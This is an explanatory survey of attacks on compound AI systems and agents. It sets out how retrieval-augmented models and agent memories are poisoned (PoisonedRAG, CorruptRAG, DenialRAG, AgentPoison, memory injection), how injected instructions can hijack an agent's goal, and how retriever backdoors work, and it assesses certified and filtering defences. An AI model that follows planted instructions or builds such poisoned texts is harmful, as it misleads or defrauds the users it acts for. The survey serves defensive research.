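# How compromised components defeat correct goals in compound AI systems

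## Compound AI systems and the ways a correct goal can be defeated

A compound AI system uses several interacting parts to do a task, such as language models, document search and outside software tools. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) contrasted such systems with a bare AI model, a statistical object that, for instance, predicts the next piece of text. One of their examples was Google's AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem, then filtered and scored them. Another was AlphaGeometry, which paired a language model that suggested geometric constructions with a symbolic engine that checked the deductions. Compound systems were already common in business by then. The group's colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of language-model applications looked up documents before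 answering.

The article gave control as one reason for building compound systems. Training influences a model, but it can almost never guarantee that the model will avoid a given behaviour. A developer who builds a system can put a filter after the model, have it cite documents, or restrict which files it may read. The article also noted that a combination such as a chatbot with a content filter can create security risks that the individual models do not have. Both points seem right, since a filter gives control only while it works, and each part a developer adds gives an attacker another target.

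Most of these systems are built from the same parts. The language model reads and writes text, including plans and requests to other parts. A retriever selects documents for the model to read, and answering from those documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Memory holds notes from earlier sessions. Tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment service, look things up or act on the world. A search procedure generates candidate outputs, and an evaluator scores them. In the simplest case, the search procedure samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The orchestrator decides which part runs next and what it receives. It can be ordinary program code or the language model itself, in which case the system is usually called an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds an interface to other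 agents but has no separate entry for evaluators. They need one here because, when a system generates many candidates, the evaluator's scores determine the final choice.

### A model with five routes

Write the top-level objective, the goal that the user or developer specified, as a function U(a, s): the worth of taking action a when the true state of the world is s. A system that knew s and could compare every possible action would take the one with the highest U. A real system works with substitutes:

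- Retrievers and tools supply ŝ, an estimate of the state.
- The search procedure proposes C, a set of candidate actions, usually a tiny part of what is possible.
- The evaluator ranks the candidates by Û(a, ŝ), its own estimate of U.
- Tools carry out the top-ranked candidate, â. What actually happens in the world is T(â).

The user ends up with U(T(â), s). This is the best result available if the system's beliefs are accurate (ŝ = s), its candidates C include the best action, its scores are correct (Û = U) and its chosen action is executed unchanged (T(â) = â). So when a system still pursuing U does worse, at least one of these four has failed. Corruption therefore enters through beliefs, candidates, scores or execution.

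A fifth route is through the goal. An attacker places instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the model follows them, and the system begins to pursue some other objective V. The text of U remains unaltered in the user's request but no longer influences what happens.

Replacing the goal differs from corrupting the scores, even though an evaluator that ranks by V can be described mathematically as one with a very bad Û. A system with corrupted scores still compares candidates for the user's task, so the worst it can do is pick the worst of them. A system with a replaced goal also generates new candidates, and the damage it can do is limited only by what its tools permit.

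Few agents explicitly compute anything like Û, so the model is best used to locate failures. It classifies routes to failure rather than components, since one component can open several routes. A single retrieved document can carry a false fact (beliefs), flattering language that sways a judge (scores) or an instruction (goal). Often one language model estimates the state, proposes the candidates and scores them, so an attacker who controls its weights can use every route.

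### The printer

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the cheapest printer that prints in colour and on both sides of the page. Three printers are for sale. Let U be minus the printer's price if it meets the specification, and −1,000 if it does not.

| Printer | Price | Meets the specification? | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 | Yes | −180 |
| B | $240 | Yes | −240 |
| C | $140 | No, single-sided only | −1,000 |

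The agent should buy A.

Start with beliefs. The seller of C plants a product page that lists double-sided printing. The retriever finds the page, ŝ now contains a false fact, and C's estimated worth rises to −140, ahead of A's −180. The agent buys C. Given what it had read, every later step was correct. (Researchers have planted false documents of this kind in real knowledge bases.)

In the candidate route, the agent may choose wrongly without reading anything false. For example, the seller of B might run a price-comparison tool and drop A from its results. The agent then compares B with C, correctly rejects C, and pays $60 more than it would have for A. This is hard to detect afterwards because the log of the agent's work omits A but contains no false statements.

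For the score route, suppose all three printers are on the list with correct facts, and a model judge ranks them. A leads B by 60, so the judge still ranks A above B if its error on each printer is smaller than 30. To get the agent to buy B, the seller has to add a little more than 60 to B's score, perhaps through wording that the judge happens to reward or by tampering with the judge's training data.

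A compromised tool can defeat a correct goal when it executes the agent's decision. The agent picks A and sends the order to a purchasing tool that an attacker controls. The tool orders B, keeps a commission, and returns a confirmation for A. The agent reasons correctly throughout, but its record of the purchase is false.

Last, an attack can change the goal itself. Suppose a product page contains hidden text that the model takes as an instruction to buy gift cards and send the codes to a stranger. The agent may still hold accurate facts about all three printers, but it is no longer trying to buy one.

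In each case the user's request was correct, and wording "cheapest" or "both sides" more carefully would have changed nothing. If the corrupted page, tool or judge is replaced with an uncorrupted one, the agent buys A in response to the same request.

Other writers classify these attacks differently. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, uses the fighter pilot's cycle of observe, orient, decide and act, and finds openings for an attacker at all four steps. It puts injected instructions under "observe", along with stickers that fool a camera. Both do enter at that step, but the stickers corrupt the system's beliefs while the instructions can change its goal, so this section treats the goal as a separate route. A Google DeepMind paper, as described in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, sorts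 attacks by their target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, a network of several agents, or the human supervisor. Attacks on memory fit under beliefs, though the harm comes some time after the false memory is planted. The supervisor is a useful addition because a person who approves purchases is in effect a last evaluator, whose judgement can also be corrupted by a misleading summary or too many requests for approval.

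### Attacks, accidents and badly stated goals

A component is compromised when an attacker controls or can steer its output, and faulty when it is merely wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It defines an "integrity violation" as an attacker's interference that makes a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's. This can happen without any malfunction. Schneier on Security notes that an AI can interpret its inputs accurately and still be fully corrupt. The planted page for printer C is an example.

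Whether the error is accidental or deliberate hardly matters to the user making a single purchase, who gets a single-sided printer either way, but it matters a lot for estimating risk. Suppose one product page in a hundred wrongly lists double-sided printing by accident. In the example, the mistake does harm only if it falls on C, the one unsuitable printer cheaper than A, so the chance of harm is 1 in 100. If the agent checks a second catalogue with independent errors, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. An attacker, however, edits only C's page, and edits it in both catalogues if both accept text from sellers. A low average error rate and a second catalogue then give little protection. The contrast is less sharp for systems that search through many candidates, because choosing the highest score also tends to pick out the evaluator's largest accidental errors.

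A badly specified goal is a separate problem. Suppose printer A takes $120 cartridges that run out every month, and the user cared about running costs but forgot to mention them. Every page is true, the judge is accurate, and the tool orders what the agent chose, but the user still regrets the purchase. Replacing components would not help, because they were already working correctly. Only changing U would. Real cases can involve both problems. If the user had asked for "a good printer", a listing that swayed the judge would have exploited both the vagueness of the request and the weakness of the judge.

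### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file that a user named. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

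Hardy concluded that the code, correct when it was written, became wrong on the day the engineers added the permission. From then on the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file and use the user's token for debugging output. A user without rights to the billing file would have no token for it to pass on.

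A shopping agent is also a deputy. It holds the user's authority to spend, and it reads text written by sellers. A seller has no authority to charge the user's card but may be able to get the agent to do it. Chu describes the underlying flaw as an inversion of trust: developers should rank highest, then operators, then users, then the environment, yet most agents treat a tool's output as authoritative.

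Developers may not be able to fix this inside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a language model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line instead of its task. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it processes both instructions and data as text to continue. This argument does not rule out limits outside the model. On this view, a designer should assume that an attacker who can inject text may be able to do anything the agent's tools allow. If the printer agent's only tool is a payment card with a $200 limit, the gift-card attack can take at most $200.

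### Describing the attacker

Any claim that a component is secure depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and know. The first part of a threat model is the attacker's access. NIST lists four kinds for generative AI: control over training data, control over the model's parameters, query access (the ability to send inputs and see outputs), and "resource control", which is write access to documents or web pages that the model will read. In many settings, write access is the easiest of these to get, since every seller with a product page has it.

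An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most query it. Grey-box attackers fall in between. The printer seller might have write access to one page without knowing which model will read it. If the agent runs on a model whose weights are public, the same seller can have far more knowledge with the same access, and can test drafts of the page on a private copy of the model first.

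Attackers' access can also extend to the hardware. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank attackers by their access, from remote users to people with physical access to the hardware, and argue that an attacker with little access can chain attacks to achieve what would otherwise require more. In their example, an attacker who can only send text uses it to trigger a bug in a software library. The bug makes the machine access certain rows of memory repeatedly, which flips bits in the model's stored weights.

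The usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. A low rate can mislead when an attacker can easily make many attempts. At 1% per attempt, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. The rate can also miss how compound systems fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a filter, a classifier and a tool interface may each do well in isolation but fail against an attacker who chains them over a long interaction, which single-turn success rates hardly capture.

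The figure depends most on who was attacking. A test against a fixed set of old attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs an attack against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. The attackers also had ample computing power, on the long-standing principle that a defence should hold against someone who knows how it works and has the resources to attack it. A near-zero rate from a weaker test is therefore little evidence that the printer agent would withstand a determined seller.

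## False documents planted in a knowledge base

The seller of printer C corrupted the agent's beliefs with one false product page. The attack required the retriever to select the page and the model to accept it over whatever else it read. Since 2024, several research groups have measured how often an attacker can achieve both.

### How dense retrieval selects documents

Nearly all of their tests use dense retrieval, which compares texts by meaning rather than by shared words. Before any question arrives, a neural network called an encoder converts each text T in the knowledge base to a vector f_T(T), a list of several hundred numbers. When a user asks a question Q, an encoder converts it to a vector f_Q(Q) of the same length. The retriever scores every text by how closely the two vectors align, often with the dot product f_Q(Q) · f_T(T). It then passes the k highest-scoring texts (researchers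 often set k to 5) to the language model along with the question.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and a user's question about whether printer C prints on both sides becomes (0.8, 0.6). The manufacturer's specification sheet, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A review of ink prices, at (1, 0), scores 0.80. If the seller plants a text that opens with the user's own question, its vector might be (0.75, 0.66), which scores 0.996 and ranks first. The score doesn't depend on whether a text is true or who wrote it.

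### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M questions Q₁ … Q_M and a wrong answer Rᵢ for each, and may add N texts per question to the knowledge base D. Call the whole set of added texts Γ, and write E(Q, D ∪ Γ) for the k texts that the retriever returns from the corrupted knowledge base. The attacker chooses Γ to maximise the share of questions that get the wrong answer:

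(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The bracket counts 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise.

Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add texts but cannot read the knowledge base or query the model, and who therefore cannot directly solve for texts that produce the wrong answer. They instead derived two conditions for each malicious text. The text must rank among the top k for its question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the wrong answer when given only that text (the generation condition).

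These conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer. The group therefore built each text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means joining them end to end. S is meant to get the text retrieved, and I to produce the wrong answer. To write I, the attacker has a language model generate a short passage supporting the wrong answer, checks that a model reading only that passage gives that answer, and tries again if it does not. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as S, because no other text is more similar to it. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can tune S further.

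The main test used 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark whose knowledge base comes from Wikipedia. With five malicious texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Each malicious text took fewer than two calls to GPT-4 to write, on average, and combined the question with a passage meant to elicit the attacker's answer. Planting the question alone succeeded 3% of the time, and planting the passage alone succeeded 69% of the time. Giving the attacker access to the retriever's weights did not raise PaLM 2's 97% rate.

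This result is less surprising than it looks, because the model read almost none of the millions of clean texts. The attacker had planted five texts, the retriever passed on five, and about 96% of what the model read was malicious. The 97% therefore mostly measures how a model answers when nearly all its evidence supports the same falsehood. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, reran the attack with 50 retrieved texts, at most five of them malicious, and GPT-3.5-turbo still gave the attacker's answer to between 64% and 87% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The attack evidently works better when most of the retrieved texts are malicious, but it doesn't require that.

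### From five documents to one

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG with only one text per question, and its success on Natural Questions fell to between 52% and 69% across four GPT models. The paper also introduces CorruptRAG, another attack that uses one text. The text opens with the question, describes the correct answer as outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information. In one version, a language model rewrites the text as a coherent passage so that the false claim can also affect related questions. CorruptRAG succeeded 84–98% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini across three benchmarks.

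One planted text can beat four honest ones, perhaps because it gives a reason why other sources disagree. A text that merely asserts a wrong answer is one source against several, but a reader who accepts a text that also explains the disagreement would expect to find it. One of Zhang and colleagues' defence tests fits this explanation. A defence meant to bring in more correct material cut the success rate of the single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, but cut CorruptRAG's only from 97% to about 80%.

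*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) extends this idea with a passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and gives a specific reason to reject it. In the paper's example, a season of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes and the attacker wants the model to answer 24. The passage claims that summaries listing 23 counted a two-part finale as one episode. When the passage asserted the wrong answer without the denial, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 17 percentage points across three benchmarks and four models. Attackers had usually avoided mentioning the correct answer, presumably because they feared reminding the model of it, but this result suggests that naming and rejecting it is often more effective.

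*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) plants documents that acknowledge the old answer, invent events that overturned it, and list institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. Its success rate was 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO, across four small models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters.

These figures are weaker evidence than the others. The index for Natural Questions held only 115–127 clean passages alongside 100 poisoned ones, so the retriever could hardly fail to return poisoned ones. In a second test with nominally the same model, retriever and settings, the rate was 71% rather than 88%. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack, which was at most 11 points. The tests support the claim that an invented history can persuade small models, but they do not establish that it works better than CorruptRAG's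 blunter approach.

### How newer models fare

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran several one-document attacks on eight models under the same conditions, using only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives success rates for five of the models, averaged over the three benchmarks. The planted document contains a false fact, except in the last column, where it contains a command to give the wrong answer.

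| Model | PoisonedRAG (bare assertion) | CorruptRAG ("outdated") | DenialRAG (reasoned denial) | Direct command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 77% | 90% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 79% | 40% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 52% | 52% | 37% |

Newer models resist some of these attacks better, but there is no steady improvement. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o on every attack in the table. GPT-5.5 resisted DenialRAG fairly well but gave CorruptRAG's answer 79% of the time. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but can't as easily check a claim that the facts have changed. This seems plausible, since developers add retrieval largely so that recent documents can override outdated training, and CorruptRAG imitates a recent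 document.

The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons within the table. Zhang and colleagues measured 85–89% for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG on GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 36–57% for the same attack on a model of the same name. The choice of questions may explain part of the gap. OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.5, and their rates could be higher or lower.

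### Why filters miss a false fact

A detector can look for commands to the model, since they are out of place in an encyclopedia. It is harder to detect a false sentence about the number of episodes in a season, which has the same form as a true one. The detector would need information about the series, and a system that could already answer the question reliably would have little need of the document.

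Zhang and colleagues tested how well a language model could detect direct commands and CorruptRAG attacks. It caught 95% of direct commands and wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs. In the CorruptRAG test, it caught 10% of attacks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean inputs, so an alarm was, if anything, evidence that the input was clean. Warning the answering model about injected instructions lowered the success rate of direct commands from 78% to 63%, while CorruptRAG's stayed at 92–94%.

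Perplexity filters flag text that a language model rates as unlikely, such as the near-gibberish that some older attacks produced. PoisonedRAG's texts consist of an ordinary question and a passage written by GPT-4, so they read normally. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most of them also rejected a large share of clean texts. Bin Munir and colleagues note that such passages are often more fluent than genuine web pages.

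Paraphrasing targets the retrieval condition. The system rewords the user's question before searching, so that a text built around the original wording might no longer rank near the top. But dense retrieval matches meaning, and a paraphrase has nearly the same meaning. PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%, and CorruptRAG's from 97% to 91%. An attacker can therefore usually succeed by anticipating roughly what users will ask, which weakens the objection that a real attacker would not know their exact questions.

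Both defences failed even though the attackers had not adapted their texts to either one. Defences that process documents separately, or compare them, reduce the attacks' success much more. The next section examines what these defences can guarantee.

### Poisoning an agent's memory

Long-term memory is a knowledge base that the agent fills as it works. The agent stores records of past tasks and retrieves the relevant ones for a new task, often by the same comparison of vectors. An attacker must therefore get the agent to store the poison, a step that PoisonedRAG does not require. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) treats writing the poison into memory, retrieving it later, and using it as separate steps of the attack.

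Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed in *AgentPoison* that the attacker can insert records directly into the knowledge base. They tested agents for driving, question answering and health records. Their method searches for a short trigger phrase that moves any question containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, where the planted records also sit. Questions without the trigger retrieve ordinary records, and performance on them fell by less than 1%. With the trigger, the retriever returned planted records 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The attacker still has to get the trigger into the user's question. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such assumptions about access impractical, and the criticism is partly fair.

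*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that an ordinary user can carry out just by sending queries to an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that leads the agent to reason that A's records are now filed under patient B. The agent stores the question together with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats the request with shorter and shorter remarks, until the stored question looks like any other. When somebody later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these stored entries as worked examples and looks up patient B instead. On agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of injections entered memory and 76.8% of attacks succeeded. Giving each user a separate memory would block this attack unless the attacker hijacked the victim's account.

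The attacker may not need to be a user. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one poisoned passage to a tool's output during an agent's first task and watched its later tasks. The passages were instructions rather than false facts, so they attack the agent's goal as well as its beliefs, but they reach later tasks through memory in the same way. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the passage influenced at least one later task in 15–46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. After the researchers optimised the passages for each memory system, the range was 30–71%.

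Four of the five systems stored the unoptimised poison almost every time. The exception, Mem0, uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and it stored the poison in 61% of runs. Optimising the poison raised that to 77%. *MemPoison* (2026) covers attacks designed to survive this kind of selection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents are easier to exploit when they write and retrieve memories more aggressively.

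Existing harmless memories offer some protection because they compete with the poisoned content for retrieval. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless sessions, the poisoned content influenced at most about 5% of later tasks. But each run was a long series of tasks, and in the worst affected of the five systems, 45% of runs still included at least one affected task.

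### A backdoor in the retriever

In the attacks so far, the retriever works as designed, but an attacker who controls its weights can corrupt the ranking itself. They could train a backdoor into the question encoder so that a particular word, such as a brand name, moves a question's vector next to that of a chosen document, while the encoder handles all other questions normally. AgentPoison gets a similar effect from an unmodified encoder by searching for a suitable trigger. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose a word that users already type.

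Such a retriever could mislead the system without a false document. Like the price-comparison tool that dropped printer A, it could keep A's accurate page out of the top k whenever someone asks for a cheap printer. A developer who checked every document in the knowledge base would find nothing wrong. They would be more likely to notice the problem if they ran the same questions through an independently trained retriever and looked for documents that only one of the two returns, though this test could also miss a rare trigger.

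Zou and colleagues consider this kind of attack difficult when a developer uses a retriever released by a large company such as Meta or Google. That is reasonable if the developer downloads the original from a trusted publisher, but less so if the developer uses a copy that a stranger has modified and re-uploaded. The success rates above don't measure this risk because all of those attacks leave the retriever's weights unchanged.

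### Who can write to the knowledge base

Every rate in this section applies only once the malicious text is in the collection being searched. The difficulty of planting it there varies greatly. A seller can add it to their own product page, whereas adding it to a company's internal knowledge base might require an insider or a compromised account. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a search engine still has to index it and rank it highly, and these experiments mostly omit that step.

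Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Editors may soon reverse a false edit, which limits the damage to a system that reads the live site. A knowledge base built from a copy saved before the reversal keeps the falsehood until somebody rebuilds it.

Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks, the link opens an AI assistant with a prompt meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The company therefore doesn't need access to anyone's memory store. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. This counts attempts, not how many assistants stored the instruction or changed a recommendation.

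## Guaranteed answers when some retrieved documents are malicious

Testing a defence against known ways of planting false documents can't show how bad the worst case is. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to bound the worst case directly in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their system, RobustRAG, comes with a certificate, which is a proof that a property holds for every attack within a stated limit.

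The limit here is a number of passages. The retriever returns k passages, and the attacker may insert up to k′ of their own, with any wording and at any rank, while knowing the question, the model and the defence. Let M(r, a) be 1 if response r contains the correct answer a, and 0 if it does not. RobustRAG has τ-robustness on a question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that such an attacker could cause.

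If τ = 1, the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes. Certified accuracy is the share of benchmark questions with τ = 1. Computing τ requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so researchers can do it on a benchmark, but an operator can't do it for a live question. If users ask questions like the benchmark's, the operator can use certified accuracy to estimate how many of those questions are safe, but not to identify which ones.

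### Ten passages, one malicious

RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers, so a malicious passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. Separating the groups should also weaken CorruptRAG's claim that the correct answer is outdated, because the model never reads that claim alongside the passages it is meant to discredit.

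If a system retrieves k = 10 passages, one per group, and an attacker inserts k′ = 1 malicious passage, that passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one and leaves nine honest passages. For a multiple-choice question, the system can take a vote. If the honest passages split 6–3, the attacker can only narrow the vote to 6–4 and still loses. If they split 5–4, the attacker can force a tie, so the system can no longer guarantee the answer. The winning answer is guaranteed when its lead among the honest passages is larger than k′.

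Free-text answers are harder to count, since "single-sided" and "Printer C is single-sided" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG's first method extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least μ = min(αn, β) answers, where n is the number of groups that gave an answer rather than "I don't know". The model then answers the question using only those keywords. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3.

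Suppose a user asks whether printer C prints on one side or both, and all nine honest passages yield an answer. The attacker's answer brings n to 10, so a keyword needs two mentions.

| Honest answers containing the keyword | Count after the attack | Does the keyword survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2 or more | Always |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | The attacker decides |
| 0 | At most 1 | Never |

If no honest answer contains "double-sided", the malicious page cannot add it to the keywords. But if one honest reviewer made that mistake, the attacker can repeat it, and "double-sided" is kept alongside "single-sided". The model receives the two words in alphabetical order without their counts, so its input doesn't show that one appeared in eight answers and the other in two. To certify the question, the researchers run the model on every set of keywords the attacker could produce and require the right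 answer each time.

By the same arithmetic, the threshold falls when few passages are useful. If only four honest passages yield an answer, the attacker's passage brings n to 5 and the threshold is 1, so the attacker's keyword survives even if no other passage contains it.

The second method works during generation. For each possible next token (a word or part of one), the model computes a probability from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds these up. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token has 6.2 from the nine honest passages and the runner-up has 2.1, an attacker with one passage can raise the runner-up to at most 3.1. For long answers, RobustRAG also requires a minimum lead η, and if the lead is smaller, it uses the token the model would have chosen without documents. The leading token is certain to win if its lead among the honest passages exceeds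 η + k′.

### The gap between certified and measured accuracy

On RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about the news, RobustRAG with keywords and the 2023 model Mistral-7B answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. Its certified accuracy against one malicious passage in ten was 38%, but it answered 72% correctly when Xiang and colleagues attacked it. Across their tests, RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90% in the worst cases to about 10%.

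So the worst case on those questions lies between 38% and 72%. Part of the gap comes from caution in the proof, which assumes that the attacker fully controls the answer drawn from the malicious passage and does not certify any question where more than about 15 keywords are in doubt. The rest is probably real weakness that the attacks missed. They promoted a preselected wrong answer that honest passages would rarely mention, and the keyword count is good at excluding such answers. An attacker who found an existing mistake in the honest passages and repeated it should do better. With multiple-choice questions, where the system votes and keeps the counts, the gap was much smaller, at 81% clean and 71% certified.

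Later tests suggest that the uncertified questions are a practical problem. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested CorruptRAG against RobustRAG with one planted document per question. The attack succeeded 20–74% of the time across three benchmarks and three models. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the questions it certified. Success was highest on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. Single passages there often contain no answer, which would lower the threshold as described above.

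### Removing the outliers

RobustRAG never decides which passage is malicious. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, try to find the malicious documents and remove them, so that the model can read the remaining ones together. They use a second network, the surrogate encoder, whose hidden states (the vectors it computes internally as it reads) are supposed to reflect what a document asserts. RAGSentinel works as follows:

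1. It records the hidden state h₀ for the question alone and hᵢ for the question followed by document i. The shift δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀ is the document's effect.
2. It keeps only the coordinates that respond strongly to at least one document, and shortens unusually long shifts.
3. It subtracts the average shift, to remove the topic that all the documents share. Call the remainder zᵢ.
4. It finds the geometric median of the remainders, the point whose total distance to all of them is smallest.
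5. It scores each document by how far its direction differs from that of the geometric median and from those of its nearest neighbours. A low score means agreement.

The geometric median matters because a few extreme points can't move it far. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 and a median of 3, and changing the 100 to a million leaves the median at 3.

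RAGSentinel sets its filtering radius by multiplying the score of the fifth-best document out of ten by a factor between 1 and 2, which is larger when the scores are bunched together. It flags any document outside the radius and passes the five best documents inside it to the model. At least five always fall inside, so under the published rule the model reads the five best-scoring documents whatever the factor is. Quan and colleagues nevertheless report that removing the adaptive radius weakened the defence.

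Their theorem gives conditions under which the five documents passed on are all honest. It assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are malicious, that the honest documents' remainders point in similar directions, and that at least some minimum angle separates every malicious remainder from every honest one. Further inequalities set how large this separation must be relative to the disagreement among honest documents.

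One of these inequalities is very demanding. Step 3 makes the ten remainders sum to zero, so only the malicious ones can move the centre of the honest ones away from zero. A single malicious document at distance D from the honest average moves that centre by D/10. The theorem requires this displacement to exceed 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest documents, so D must be more than 12.5 times that distance. I don't expect genuine web pages to agree that closely very often.

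The measured results are therefore better evidence for RAGSentinel than the theorem is. With one planted document in ten, attacks succeeded 3–11% of the time across three benchmarks and three models. RAGSentinel also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On HotpotQA, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 76% to 61%.

RAGSentinel's filter cannot work if false documents do not separate from honest ones. The seller of printer C could copy the manufacturer's specification sheet and change one word. That page might shift the encoder almost exactly as the real sheet does, and RAGSentinel could keep it while discarding an honest but unusual review. Quan and colleagues explicitly do not claim that every false document is separable. They also tested attackers who knew the algorithm, and attack success rose only slightly, to 11% on HotpotQA. But those attackers could not query the surrogate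 encoder. Since the default encoder is public, an operator relying on this result would have to keep their choice of encoder secret, which is a weak basis for security.

If benign documents are no longer the majority, the median moves to the malicious group and the filter starts removing benign documents. Attack success stayed below 14% when two of ten documents were planted. With four or more planted, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

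*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses geometry, but certifies something weaker. The method forms every subset of a given size, such as three documents from eight, finds the smallest ball containing more than half of the subsets, and builds the model's input from the subset at its centre. The proof bounds how far an attacker can rotate the resulting vector, but doesn't directly guarantee anything about the answer. For Mistral-7B, the bounds under attack were mostly 1.2 to 1.5 radians, or about 70 to 90 degrees, and vectors 90 degrees apart have no similarity. Measured attack success for that model was only 0–4%, so the method may work well for reasons the certificate doesn't capture.

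### Camouflage against clustering

An older filter, *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), relies on the opposite pattern, in which the malicious documents form the tight group. Attackers often generate several texts for one question with the same model and the same false answer, so the texts resemble each other. *TrustRAG* divides the retrieved documents into two clusters by their vectors and drops a cluster that is suspiciously tight. It checks word overlap first, to avoid dropping a cluster that merely pairs one malicious document with honest ones. In a second stage, the model writes what it can about the question without using the documents, compares this with the remaining documents, and discards conflicting material.

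Clustering can't help much against a single planted document. On HotpotQA with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the first stage alone reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 68% to 54%, and adding the second stage reduced it to 13%. Most of the protection came from the model's own knowledge, which was enough to answer 57% of the questions without any documents.

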